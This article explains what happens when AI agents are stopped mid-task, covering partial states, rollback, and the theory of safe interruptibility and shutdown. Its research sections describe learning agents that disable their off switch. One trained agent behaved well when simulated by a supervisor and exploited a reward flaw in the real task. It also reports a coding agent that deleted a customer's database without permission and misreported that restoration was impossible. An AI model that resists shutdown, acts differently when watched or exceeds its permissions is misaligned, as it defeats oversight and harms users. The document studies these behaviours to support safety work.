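# Interrupting AI agents mid-task: partial actions, rollback and safe interruption points

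## Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools or a robot body, and receives the result before choosing the next one. Agents write and test code, fill in web forms, book travel, answer customers and move objects. A task may take dozens of steps, so a person or a program can stop the agent when only some of them have taken effect. Stopping a chatbot mid-answer leaves only an incomplete answer, but an agent stopped while booking a trip may have paid for the flight without reserving a hotel. The traveller may well be worse off than if the agent had booked nothing.

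Most of the vocabulary and remedies for interrupting agents come from databases, payment systems and factory machines, which had to handle interruption long before language models existed. Agents are harder to interrupt safely than ordinary programs. In an ordinary program, the code sets the order of the steps, so an engineer can mark in advance where stopping does no damage. An agent's model chooses each step based on the last result, so often nobody has a list of safe stopping points.

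### The agent loop and the world outside it

A model on its own turns text into text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains to beginners that a model cannot open a file or reserve a room, so other software has to do that. This software, called the harness, runs the agent loop, executes the tool calls and receives the stop command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one such harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer that gives the model its tools and manages what the model sees.

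In each pass through the loop, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with text, a request for a tool call ("reserve this room for these nights"), or both. The harness checks whether the call is allowed, runs it if so, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* calls this round trip a turn, and the loop ends when the model replies without asking for a tool. In Anthropic's example, an agent is asked to fix failing tests. It runs the tests and sees three failures in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and then reports success. A limit of two turns would have ended the run just before the edit, leaving nothing to clean up because the agent had only run tests and read files.

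The edit is a side effect, meaning a change that an action makes outside the agent's own memory. Bookings, deleted files and moved objects are also side effects. When only some steps of a task have taken effect, the world is in a partial state. The agent's memory, which is mostly the history that the harness keeps, is separate from the world, and the harness fully controls only the memory. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for managing the side effects of agents' tool calls, points out that a harness can restore an agent's memory to an earlier moment without undoing an email, a booking or an update to a remote service.

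The stop command, too, goes to the harness. The model may never receive any notice of it, since its only input is what the harness sends, and the harness sends nothing after a hard stop.

### How a stop arrives

The most familiar way to stop an agent is for the user to press a key. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn here lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds, rather than a single round trip of the loop. Experienced users were also more likely to use full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Its use rose from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Users who turn approval off give up the chance to refuse each action before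 it happens, so several actions may already have taken effect by the time they interrupt.

Software or hardware can also stop an agent. An operating system or a supervising program can send a kill signal that ends the harness's process. The harness can crash, or the connection to the model can fail. A timeout can expire, either on one call or on the whole task. When the host computer is shutting down in an orderly way, Anthropic's harness can give notice that the loop will end after the current turn, but a power cut ends the loop without warning.

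Budgets are a riskier way to stop an agent than people usually assume. Anthropic's development kit lets a developer cap the number of turns or the money spent. Both caps are off by default, and Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in production, which is sensible protection against runaway sessions. But neither cap takes account of where the agent is in its task, so either could stop it between two bank transfers as easily as between two searches.

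Revoking a credential stops an agent in a different way. Suppose an administrator revokes the password or access token that an agent uses to reach a booking service. The harness still runs and the model still chooses actions, but every call to that service now fails. If the agent was doing damage there, this stops it, but it also keeps the agent from repairing the damage, since cancelling a reservation usually requires the same access as making one.

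### Pausing, redirecting, cancelling, killing and undoing

People say "stop" for several operations that leave the world in different conditions. Makers of coding agents have had to give them separate buttons.

Pausing suspends the agent's loop so that it can resume from the same place. The agent keeps its memory but takes no steps. Claude Code pauses itself when it asks the user a question, and according to Anthropic, on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Conditions can change while the agent is paused. For example, a fare can rise, or another customer can take the last room.

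Redirecting an agent changes its task while the work continues. In the editor VS Code, a user can send a message that makes the agent yield after its current tool call and then change course. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* recommends this for most corrections made during a run. Redirecting seems to be what people most often want when they interrupt an agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. These shares are rough because Claude classified the interruptions.

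Agents do not handle mid-task changes to a request especially well. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 web tasks on copies of shops, forums and similar sites, where clicks and entries cause lasting changes. An agent started on an incomplete or mistaken request and, about 60% of the way through, received a message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a condition. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested and now an old one, completed 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 when it was judged by the same final goal but received no message. Even with the message, it failed almost half the tasks. The messages did not stop the agent or undo its progress, so the scores do not measure what an abandoned task leaves behind.

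Cancelling ends the current piece of work but leaves the harness running and ready for a new instruction. In Claude Code, the Escape key does this and also cancels the running tool call. GitHub says that its Copilot command-line agent instead finishes any file write in progress, to avoid corrupting the file, and then abandons the remaining planned changes. Stopping partway through the plan can still break the project. If the agent planned to rename a function in eight files and the user cancelled after the third, the program probably no longer runs.

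Killing ends the harness itself. Cancelling and killing both halt the agent, ending its activity at once with no further action, but after a kill no loop remains through which anyone could ask for a repair. Any cleanup habits the model may have learned in training have no effect, because nothing calls the model. Jobs the agent started on other computers may keep running.

Pausing or killing an agent does not undo the steps it has already taken. Coding tools are good at undoing changes to files. VS Code can restore a project to its state at an earlier point in the conversation, so Microsoft can promise that, with an agent's edits, "nothing is permanent until you say so". Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it. This protection does not extend beyond the user's own machine. Anthropic warns that actions on databases, remote services and deployments "can't be checkpointed", meaning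 that Claude Code has no saved copy from which to restore them.

Even when an agent has no way to undo an action, someone else may have one. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database without permission and told the customer that restoring it was impossible. Replit's checkpoints were then used to restore it. An agent's own account of what it can undo is therefore weak evidence, at least when nobody has given it the documentation. Replit responded by making the agent search the documentation. A manager at the data-security firm Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and anything outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

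### A half-booked trip

A weekend trip illustrates the partial states. A user wants to spend a weekend in another city and meet five guests there. An agent books a refundable flight for 400 euros, then a hotel room for 300 euros, which costs 40 euros to cancel, then a car for 150 euros, with free cancellation. Finally, it emails each guest the dates and the hotel's address. Mohammadi and colleagues explain their system with nearly the same trip, which is a good example because the steps differ in how far they can be undone.

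| Moment of the stop | What exists in the world | Price of the bookings | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first booking | Nothing | 0 euros | The whole trip |
| After the flight | A flight | 400 euros | Room, car, word to the guests |
| While the hotel call is unanswered | A flight and perhaps a room | 400 or 700 euros | Car, word to the guests, and any certainty about the room |
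| After the hotel | A flight and a room | 700 euros | Car, word to the guests |
| After the car | A flight, a room and a car | 850 euros | Word to the guests |
| After the second email | All three bookings, and two guests who know of them | 850 euros | Word to three guests |
| After the fifth email | All three bookings, and five guests who know of them | 850 euros | Nothing |

The trouble grows unevenly from row to row. Once the car is booked, the user has spent the most money but is in fairly good shape, because the trip is usable, the five emails are quick to write by hand, and cancelling everything would cost only the 40 euros for the hotel. After the second email the bookings are the same, but two people have begun to plan around them. If the user now calls off the trip, those two people need a second message, and they will still have the first one.

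The right repair also depends on why the agent stopped. If the user cancelled because the trip is off, someone should cancel the flight the agent had already booked. If the harness crashed, the user presumably still wants to travel, and the other two bookings still need to be made. The partial state is the same in both cases. Someone also has to notice that the task is incomplete. A user who has just pressed Escape is at the screen and can check what has been booked, but if the agent's budget runs out overnight, the first person to discover the missing bookings may be the traveller at the airport.

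The row with the unanswered call is the awkward one because the harness cannot tell whether the hotel booked the room. When the stop comes, the harness has sent the request but received no reply. The request may never have arrived, the hotel may have refused it, or the hotel may have booked the room while its confirmation was lost or still on the way. The log shows a call without a result in all three cases, so an agent that later resumes and repeats the call may book a second room. Cancelling the running tool call does not remove this uncertainty, because once the request is on the hotel's server, the harness can stop waiting for it but cannot withdraw it. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the case with the lost confirmation as a separate fault, "post-effect/pre-return", and inject it when they test agents.

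### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a condition that does little or no harm, with no further action needed. The classic example is a train's air brake, which engages when the pressure in the pipe drops, so a burst pipe stops the train. A fail-operational system must keep some function after a failure, at least until it has reached a safe state. Schorn (2021) gives the example of automated road vehicles, in which certain systems must keep working after a single failure long enough to hand control to a human driver or bring the vehicle into a safe state by themselves. If the steering computer simply switched off in the fast lane, the car would keep moving.

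An agent that only reads, searches or drafts can be stopped safely at any point, and so can one that works on a disposable copy of a project. When an agent's actions have side effects, stopping it mid-task is often unsafe unless some part of the system then completes the task or undoes what was done. If the agent has booked a flight but not a hotel room, for example, the room must be booked or the flight cancelled. A short script with a list of the bookings could do this instead of the model, and so could a person with a telephone. These alternatives matter when someone has stopped the agent for misbehaving and doesn't want the same model to choose further actions.

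Developers do not always start from this view. In its guidance for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to comply with genuine requests from the company to pause or stop, partly because the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism and partly because this "null action" is "rarely going to be harmful". The first reason applies even when stopping causes harm. The second is an empirical claim, and the company's study of agent use gives it only limited support. Only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible, but Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation because it could not reconstruct how the calls combined into tasks. Judged that way, the flight, the room and the car would all count as reversible, even though a traveller whose agent stopped after booking the flight would have nowhere to stay.

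## What the theory of safe interruptibility assumes about stopping

The assumption that a stopped agent does little harm is older than language-model agents. The best-known mathematical work on interrupting machines also makes it, though that work addresses a different danger, which is that an agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid its own off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that an operator can repeatedly interrupt certain kinds of learner without teaching them to resist. The proofs take almost no account of what a stop does to an unfinished task, so an agent that satisfies the paper's definition may settle on the way of working that is worst to interrupt.

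The theory is part of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to collect more reward over time. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

### The robot in the rain

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the designers give it a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing on that trip. The person only wants to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions lower the average reward for going outside, which gives a robot that learns from its rewards more reason to stay in and sort.

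Staying indoors to avoid interruption is a mild form of the problem. A robot with more options might learn to disable the button. The aim is therefore a learner that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them out. The example doesn't cover what happens to a box the robot is carrying when the rain begins. If the robot leaves the box outside, that is a minor example of a partial state.

### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

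The remedy starts by treating an interruption as part of the agent rather than as an event in its surroundings, like the rain. During an interruption the agent simply follows a different policy for a while. The full scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should begin. It might return 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff or when an operator has sent a signal.
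- The bound, θ, limits how reliably the agent obeys. It is a sequence of probabilities that rises towards 1 over time.
- The interruption policy, π-INT, supplies the agent's actions during the interruption. It might make the robot step back from the cliff or stop all motion.

An operator, in the mathematical sense, then turns any policy π into an interruptible one by mixing it with π-INT. After a history h, the probability of an action a becomes

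θ·I(h) × π-INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h)) × π(a | h)

If θ is 0.9 and I(h) is 1, the agent has a 90% chance of taking its next action from π-INT and a 10% chance of taking it from its own policy.

The agent is allowed to disregard the button sometimes because these learners have to try every action in every state repeatedly to learn its value, and a button that always worked in some state would keep the agent from ever learning about that state. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient sets θ, the probability that the button works, at 1 − c/log t, where t counts the steps and c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, the agent would still disregard the button on about one step in seven after a thousand steps, and on one in fourteen after a million. An operator who keeps the button down gets another chance at the next step. The slow schedule also guards against an operator who tries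 to interrupt at every step. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expect a faster one to be enough in practice.

The central definition (Definition 6) roughly requires the agent to end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. It considers an agent that has worked under interruptions up to some moment, after which the interruptions stop for good. The relevant gap is the difference between the most reward any policy could collect from that point and the reward the agent's own policy π would collect. The policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θ rising to 1 for which this gap shrinks to zero over time. The strong version requires this of the gap itself, while the weak version requires it only of the gap's running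 average.

This rules out the policy that earns the most under interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove it with a two-state world where γ is 0.5. In the starting state, the agent can collect 0.9 and stay, or collect 1 and move to the other state, where an interruption may force it into an action that pays nothing. Once θ reaches 0.5, an agent that takes interruptions into account does better by staying. Its discounted total is 1.8, whereas an uninterrupted agent could get 2. The gap of 0.2 never closes, so the definition excludes the cautious agent, which avoids the state where interruptions happen.

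### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), for the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, both move one entry of the table towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ in how they value what comes next, where s′ is the new state:

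- Q-learning uses r + γ × the highest entry in the table for s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ × the entry for the action that the agent actually took in s′.

Suppose a robot can enter a corridor where walking on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, and an operator makes it stand still half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values the step into the corridor at 10, because it uses only the value of the best next action. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, which is 10 on half the visits and 0 on the rest, so its estimate settles around 5. If another path is worth 7, the interruptions lead the Sarsa robot to take that path, while the Q-learning robot still enters the corridor.

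Safe-Sarsa repairs Sarsa by changing one term in the update. It uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in s′, even if the interruption forced a different one. The estimates then converge to the same values as they would without interruptions.

Whether a method learns to ignore interruptions depends on the quantity it optimises in the long run. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the dividing line is not whether the method is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the best policy while following another, although people often explain Q-learning's behaviour that way. The repaired Sarsa is on-policy and ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, do take interruptions into account. Orseau and Armstrong had left open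 whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. This gap matters here because developers commonly train language models with methods from that family.

### What the proofs leave out

Definition 6 has to hold for any interruption policy π-INT. This makes the result strong, because it covers badly designed buttons as well as good ones, but it also means that the definition places no condition on what π-INT does. A Q-learner would still be safely interruptible in the technical sense if π-INT made a robot drop whatever it was holding or switched off a car's steering on a motorway. In a footnote, El Mhamdi and colleagues describe such agents as able to learn despite being "constantly interrupted in the worst possible manner".

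The convergence results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so every change can be reversed, as when a robot goes back for a box it dropped. An agent that has emailed two of five guests about a trip cannot return to the state in which none of them had heard about it.

Orseau and Armstrong recognise that some mistakes in real environments cannot be repaired, and they prove a further result that allows for such mistakes, for an idealised agent in any deterministic, computable environment. But they compare the agent with the best policy starting from the same history. If an interruption has ruined the project, both start with the ruined project, so the comparison leaves out the damage.

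If stopping halfway through a job brings a penalty, Q-learning records that penalty in its table beside the action of stopping there. But the estimate for the earlier step that led into the job uses only the highest entry and ignores the penalty, so the penalty never affects which job the agent chooses.

The best-known test of safe interruptibility has a similar gap. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) places an agent in a small grid warehouse, where it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. The way to the goal passes through a narrow corridor where, with a probability of one half, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruptions by taking a longer path over a button. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, did not, provided that it learned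 from the action it actually carried out rather than the one it had proposed.

In the scenario behind the grid, the robot must stop to avoid colliding with other workers, but it then stands in the narrow corridor for the rest of the episode. The safety score counts only episodes without an interruption, so it doesn't measure whether the stopped robot is in anybody's way. In the same work, on the separate problem of side effects, Leike and colleagues warn against using "the agent does nothing" as a baseline when doing nothing has a bad result.

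In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a robot does not know how much its planned action is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If the action is equally likely to do 4 units of good or 2 units of harm, acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2, because a sensible human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot therefore gains by letting the human keep the ability to switch it off.

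In this game, shutdown is always worth 0. This doesn't weaken the argument, because the human decides before the action begins and only differences in value matter. Once the action is under way, the harm done by stopping changes from step to step. If stopping halfway does 10 units of harm and finishing does 2, a sensible human lets the robot finish a harmful action. The argument for deferring to the human still holds at that point, but only if the human knows what a stop would leave behind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's incentive to defer weakens as human decisions get worse, and they give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger. A user who presses Escape without knowing which bookings have gone through is a much better judge than the toddler, but may also make a bad decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the multi-step version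 of the game to future work.

### Three routes

This example shows what can go wrong when stopping an agent carries a penalty. The agent can do a job by one of three routes. Route A gives a reward of 1, but a penalty of 10 if someone stops the agent midway. Route B gives 0.9, or nothing if someone stops the agent, and a stop leaves nothing to clean up. Route C gives 0.87 and bypasses the stop button, so nobody can stop the agent. On routes A and B, the operator interrupts with a probability of 0.05.

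| Route | Value if nobody ever interrupts | Expected value with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| A: costly to stop | 1 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 |
| B: harmless to stop | 0.9 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 |
| C: bypasses the button | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A learner that ignores interruptions, as Definition 6 requires, uses the values in the middle column and chooses A, giving up almost half the value it could have had from B. A learner that counts interruptions uses the right-hand column. It ranks B far above A, as its designers would want, but ranks C above both. The right-hand column leaves out any good the operator's stops do, so C is a worse choice than it appears, and the learner cannot detect this.

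The outcome depends heavily on how often the operator interrupts. When the interruption rate is below about 1%, route A is the best of the three, even with the losses from being stopped. Between about 1% and 3.3%, the learner that counts interruptions takes B, as we would want. Above 3.3%, it goes around the button. Operators who have to interrupt often, perhaps because the agent is unreliable, therefore have the most reason to worry about this type of learner.

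Langlois and Everitt found the same split in trained agents. They used two grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues, one of which was a version of the off-switch problem. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky brings a small reward, but afterwards most of the agent's moves are random and the goal is hard to reach. A sound agent would leave both the switch and the whisky alone, but none of the four training methods they tried produced one. Agents trained with Q-learning or the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa or an evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. In single runs of the repaired Sarsa, the agent's behavior at the switch fluctuated, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to unstable training.

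They also describe a solution. A designer can sometimes tell the learner which events to ignore, so that it ignores the operator's stop but still counts the effect of the whisky. This works because the two are separate events. But when someone stops a half-finished task, the stop is both the event the agent should not resist and the cause of the damage it should try to limit.

A designer could penalize the agent for the mess a stop leaves but not for the reward it misses. The three routes then give 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.87 for C, so the agent takes B. But if it could also disable the button on route A for a 0.05 loss of reward, that option would give 0.95 with no risk of a mess, and the agent would choose it over B. An agent penalized for a messy stop gains from anything that makes the stop less likely, including tampering with the button. Making the agent indifferent to being stopped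 removes its motive to tamper, but also its motive to choose work that is safe to stop.

In this example, a penalty above 0.05 would be enough to prevent tampering. Leike and colleagues similarly suggest using rewards to teach the agent that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad. But the penalty has to cover every way of avoiding a stop, and some of them do not look like tampering. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulates the agent's behaviour and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced an agent that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

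### When several agents learn together

When more than one agent is learning, one can discourage people from interrupting another by making the interruption dangerous. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam does not brake when Bob's car is very close because he fears a collision. Since Adam's braking slows both cars, Bob's car gets more reward by following too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. Adam can still brake, but on a snowy bend he may be too afraid to. A software agent that always kept several half-finished jobs open would give its operator a similar reason to hesitate before interrupting it, even if no one intended this.

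Applying the single-agent methods to each car separately does not solve this. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a different condition, dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires that agents keep exploring every action in every state and that updates to their value estimates not depend on how likely interruptions are. Learners that see one another's actions can meet this condition with a rule like Q-learning's. If they see only their own actions, they also need a signal whenever any of them is interrupted, so that they can discard what they observed at that step. Discarding those steps removes the bias, but it also removes the agents' only direct experience of what a stop does.

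### When the interruption is a retreat

These objections may be misplaced, because the theory was meant to explain incentives. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2016 announcement, *new paper safely interruptible agents*, likewise presented the work as a contribution to corrigibility, the study of agents that accept correction. On this view, designing a good π-INT is a separate job for whoever builds the agent, and the π-INT can move the agent to safety instead of freezing it on the spot. Orseau and Armstrong describe the operator as leading the agent into a safer situation, and in their example the robot in the rain ends up indoors.

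The three-route example supports this reply. Suppose a well-designed retreat reduces the loss from stopping on route A from 10 to 0.5. Route A is then worth 0.925 even with interruptions, which is more than either of the others, and both kinds of learner choose it. The same is true whenever the loss is below 1.6. The learner that counts interruptions would still be tempted to disable the button if doing so sacrificed little enough reward, but it would have much less to gain. Reducing the loss from stops therefore improves the learner's incentives as well as limiting the mess, without changing the learning method.

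Still, somebody has to supply a retreat that works from wherever the agent is. Stepping back from a cliff takes little knowledge of the task, but retreating from a half-booked trip requires finding out which bookings exist and whether the user still wants to travel. The theory doesn't explain how to do this. It also doesn't include a formal condition for when a shutdown is harmless, which a separate line of work addresses.

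*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) partly provides for a retreat. Its button halts the physical robot and lets a human steer it to safety by remote control. Meanwhile, the agent's software continues in a simulation that keeps giving rewards, so the agent never learns to associate the button with lost reward. The human can deal with whatever the robot was doing, but the design assumes that freezing the robot first is harmless until the human has control. The agent continues the task in the simulation while the real task is left half-finished, so it gets no experience of the partial state either.

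Orseau and Armstrong come closest to the problem of unfinished work in their conclusion, where they list "scheduled interruptions" as an open question. An operator might switch a robot off every night at two o'clock for an hour, or give it notice of a stop at a set time. The paper's aim is for the agent to accept the interruption and also prepare its current tasks so that the stop does as little damage as possible. Orseau and Armstrong write that this "may require a completely different solution". The difficulty is in their definition, which measures the agent against a future without interruptions. By that standard, a robot that puts its boxes down at five to two does worse than one that goes on carrying them. The loss recurs every night, so even its running average never shrinks to zero.

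## States in which an agent can be stopped without harm

Whether stopping an agent does harm depends on its state, how the operator stops it, and how long everyone then leaves the task alone. For example, once a warehouse robot has put its boxes down, the operator can switch it off for an hour without leaving a mess. But if the robot is still off when the forklifts arrive several hours later, the boxes will be in the way.

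### A state, a procedure and a period

A state is a safe interruption point for a given stopping procedure and a given period if two conditions hold when the operator applies the procedure and nobody then works on the task until the period ends:

- At no time in the period is anyone worse off than if the task had never begun.
- No repair falls due before the period ends.

"Nobody" includes the agent, the user and any other agent on the job. Events outside the task continue, so fares can rise and deadlines can pass.

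The procedure matters because the same state can be safe under one kind of stop and unsafe under another. Suppose an agent has started a calculation on a rented computer that bills by the hour. If the operator only kills the harness, the calculation keeps running and the bill keeps growing. Ending the rented session as well stops both the calculation and the charges. The period also matters, as in the half-booked trip. If the airline refunds the flight in full until Friday noon, an agent that has booked only the flight is at a safe interruption point until then.

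This definition of a safe interruption point compares the result of a stop with what would exist if the task had never begun. If the comparison were with the finished task instead, no state would be safe, because every stop gives up the benefit of finishing. Under the definition, an agent that has deleted a customer's only database has no safe interruption point left, although the operator should probably stop it at once before it deletes more. The definition covers only what a stop leaves behind, so whether to stop anyway, and how long to wait for a better moment, is a separate decision.

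### Consistent, saved and reversible states

Engineers often check whether a state is consistent, saved or reversible, which is easier than checking whether the agent can safely stop there. A state is consistent if the data breaks none of its rules, such as the rule that every payment belongs to an order. It is saved if the harness has kept a copy from which the agent can resume. It is reversible if later actions can still restore the earlier state.

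A state can be consistent, checkpointed and reversible and still be a bad place to stop. Suppose an agent is moving a household's insurance to a new company. It cancels the old policy from midnight and is about to buy the new one when its budget runs out at eight in the evening. Both insurers' records are in order, the harness has a checkpoint, and a phone call before midnight would reinstate the old policy. The state is safe for those four hours, but nobody calls, and from midnight the house has no cover.

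An agent can sometimes be stopped safely even when its work is inconsistent, unsaved or irreversible. A half-edited inventory in a scratch folder is inconsistent but harms nobody as long as nobody uses it. An agent that has only compared insurance quotes may have saved nothing, but stopping it means repeating only a few minutes of work. An agent that has bought the new policy and emailed the mortgage lender cannot take the email back, but stopping there does no damage.

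An agent can pass an interruption test even if it stops in an unsafe state. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that automatically generates safety tests for agents, includes a group of interruption scenarios. An agent passes if, after the stop, it only observes, pauses, holds or cancels queued operations, saves a checkpoint, reports its status and asks for permission to resume. The insurance agent would pass while leaving the house without cover, and would fail if it bought the missing policy first. These criteria are reasonable for a test of obedience, and the status report helps, since a user who reads it at nine still has three hours to call the insurer.

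### Caution in the theory of shutdown

The closest formal counterpart to a safe interruption point is a condition called caution. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models a shutdown as a chain of events. An AI system makes a decision that may influence a human, and the human then requests shutdown or does not. The system decides whether to obey, then shuts down or keeps running. The utility U measures how good the result is for the human. Obeying and shutting down are separate events because a system may try to obey and fail, for instance if it has created other programs that keep running.

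A system is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience means that it is certain to shut down when the human requests it.
- Vigilance is a condition on the human, which the system has to ensure. The human must request shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, it has a higher expected utility than letting the system continue.
- Caution means that the expected utility of shutting down is at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome.

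Without caution, a system could obey every request and keep its user fully informed, yet make itself so indispensable that nobody could stop it in practice. The insurance agent does this on a small scale when it cancels the old policy first, because a user who understood the situation at five to midnight would not press the stop button.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable system has an expected utility of at least 0. When shutting down is better than continuing, the vigilant human asks the system to shut down and it complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The system therefore does at least as well as it would by always shutting down, and caution guarantees that shutting down is worth at least 0. Without caution, the system still does at least as well as it would by always shutting down, but shutting down could itself be disastrous.

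Caution is weaker than the definition of a safe interruption point in one respect: it only constrains the average outcome. If a stop brings a gain of 1 in nine cases out of ten and a loss of 5 in the tenth, the average is 0.4 and the system counts as cautious, but the user in the tenth case still suffers the loss. Carey and Everitt treat each time step as its own shutdown problem, which separates early stops from late ones but still averages over everything that might be true at that step. Their model also doesn't represent the stopping procedure or the period separately. They acknowledge that "shutdown" needs a better definition for advanced systems, since just switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous. Ideally, they write, the system would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

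A bigger difficulty is that U is the human's true utility function. A designer who knew U could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for a stop button, which protects people when the designer gets the utility function wrong. Carey and Everitt raise this objection to their own algorithm, which maximises a reward subject to the three conditions.

One approach is to decide in advance in which states an agent may be stopped. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) offers a definition of shutdown that can satisfy caution if only the states in which the agent shuts down harmlessly count as "safe". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly limits the duty to shut down to specified circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. Somebody still has to specify these states or circumstances,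 which is feasible for a narrow task. For example, a developer can know that a household does not want a night without insurance without having a full account of its values. But nobody can list in advance the states that an agent with an open-ended job will reach.

### Why doing nothing is a poor baseline

Carey and Everitt also suggest training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, which does not require knowing the user's exact values. This training needs a baseline to measure effects against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) replaces the agent's reward r with r − β × d, where d is the current state's deviation from the baseline and β is the weight of the penalty.

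"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" compares three baselines for measuring an agent's side effects in small grid worlds. When the baseline was the starting state, some agents took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it, since an eaten dish cannot return to its starting state. When the baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back, because it would have broken without them. The stepwise baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, avoided both problems.

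"Doing nothing" here has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define without reference to the task. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for side effects, warns that the stepwise baseline may make agents passive "precisely when safety demands that they act".

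The objection is more serious for stopping than for coffee. If impact is measured against the agent being switched off, switching it off scores zero, even when the car crashes. A low impact score is therefore not evidence of caution. Training with these penalties can also undermine obedience. In another grid world, Krakovna and colleagues found that some penalties based on inaction led the agent to disable its off switch. These penalties counted only lost options, and versions that counted any difference from the baseline did not have this effect.

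Comparing the stopped state with one in which the task never began gives the right answer for the car, because a car that never set off is parked. As a training signal, this comparison would resemble the baseline that made agents put the vase back, so it is better suited to an engineer's check than to a reward. It is also harder to apply when the process was already running before the agent took over. If an agent takes control of an electricity network at noon, the right comparison is with a network still under human control, because the human controller would have stayed in charge without the agent.

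### What programmers settled for

Programmers have solved narrower versions of the problem, in which harm means damage to a program's data. A program can run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. A thread locks a shared object before changing it, so that the others wait until the change is complete. Java once had a command, Thread.stop, that killed a thread at any point. *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, explains that the killed thread then released all its locks. If it had taken 100 euros out of one account and not yet added them to another, the other threads would continue with a total that was 100 euros short. OpenJDK calls such objects "damaged" and notes that the corruption might show up only hours or days later.

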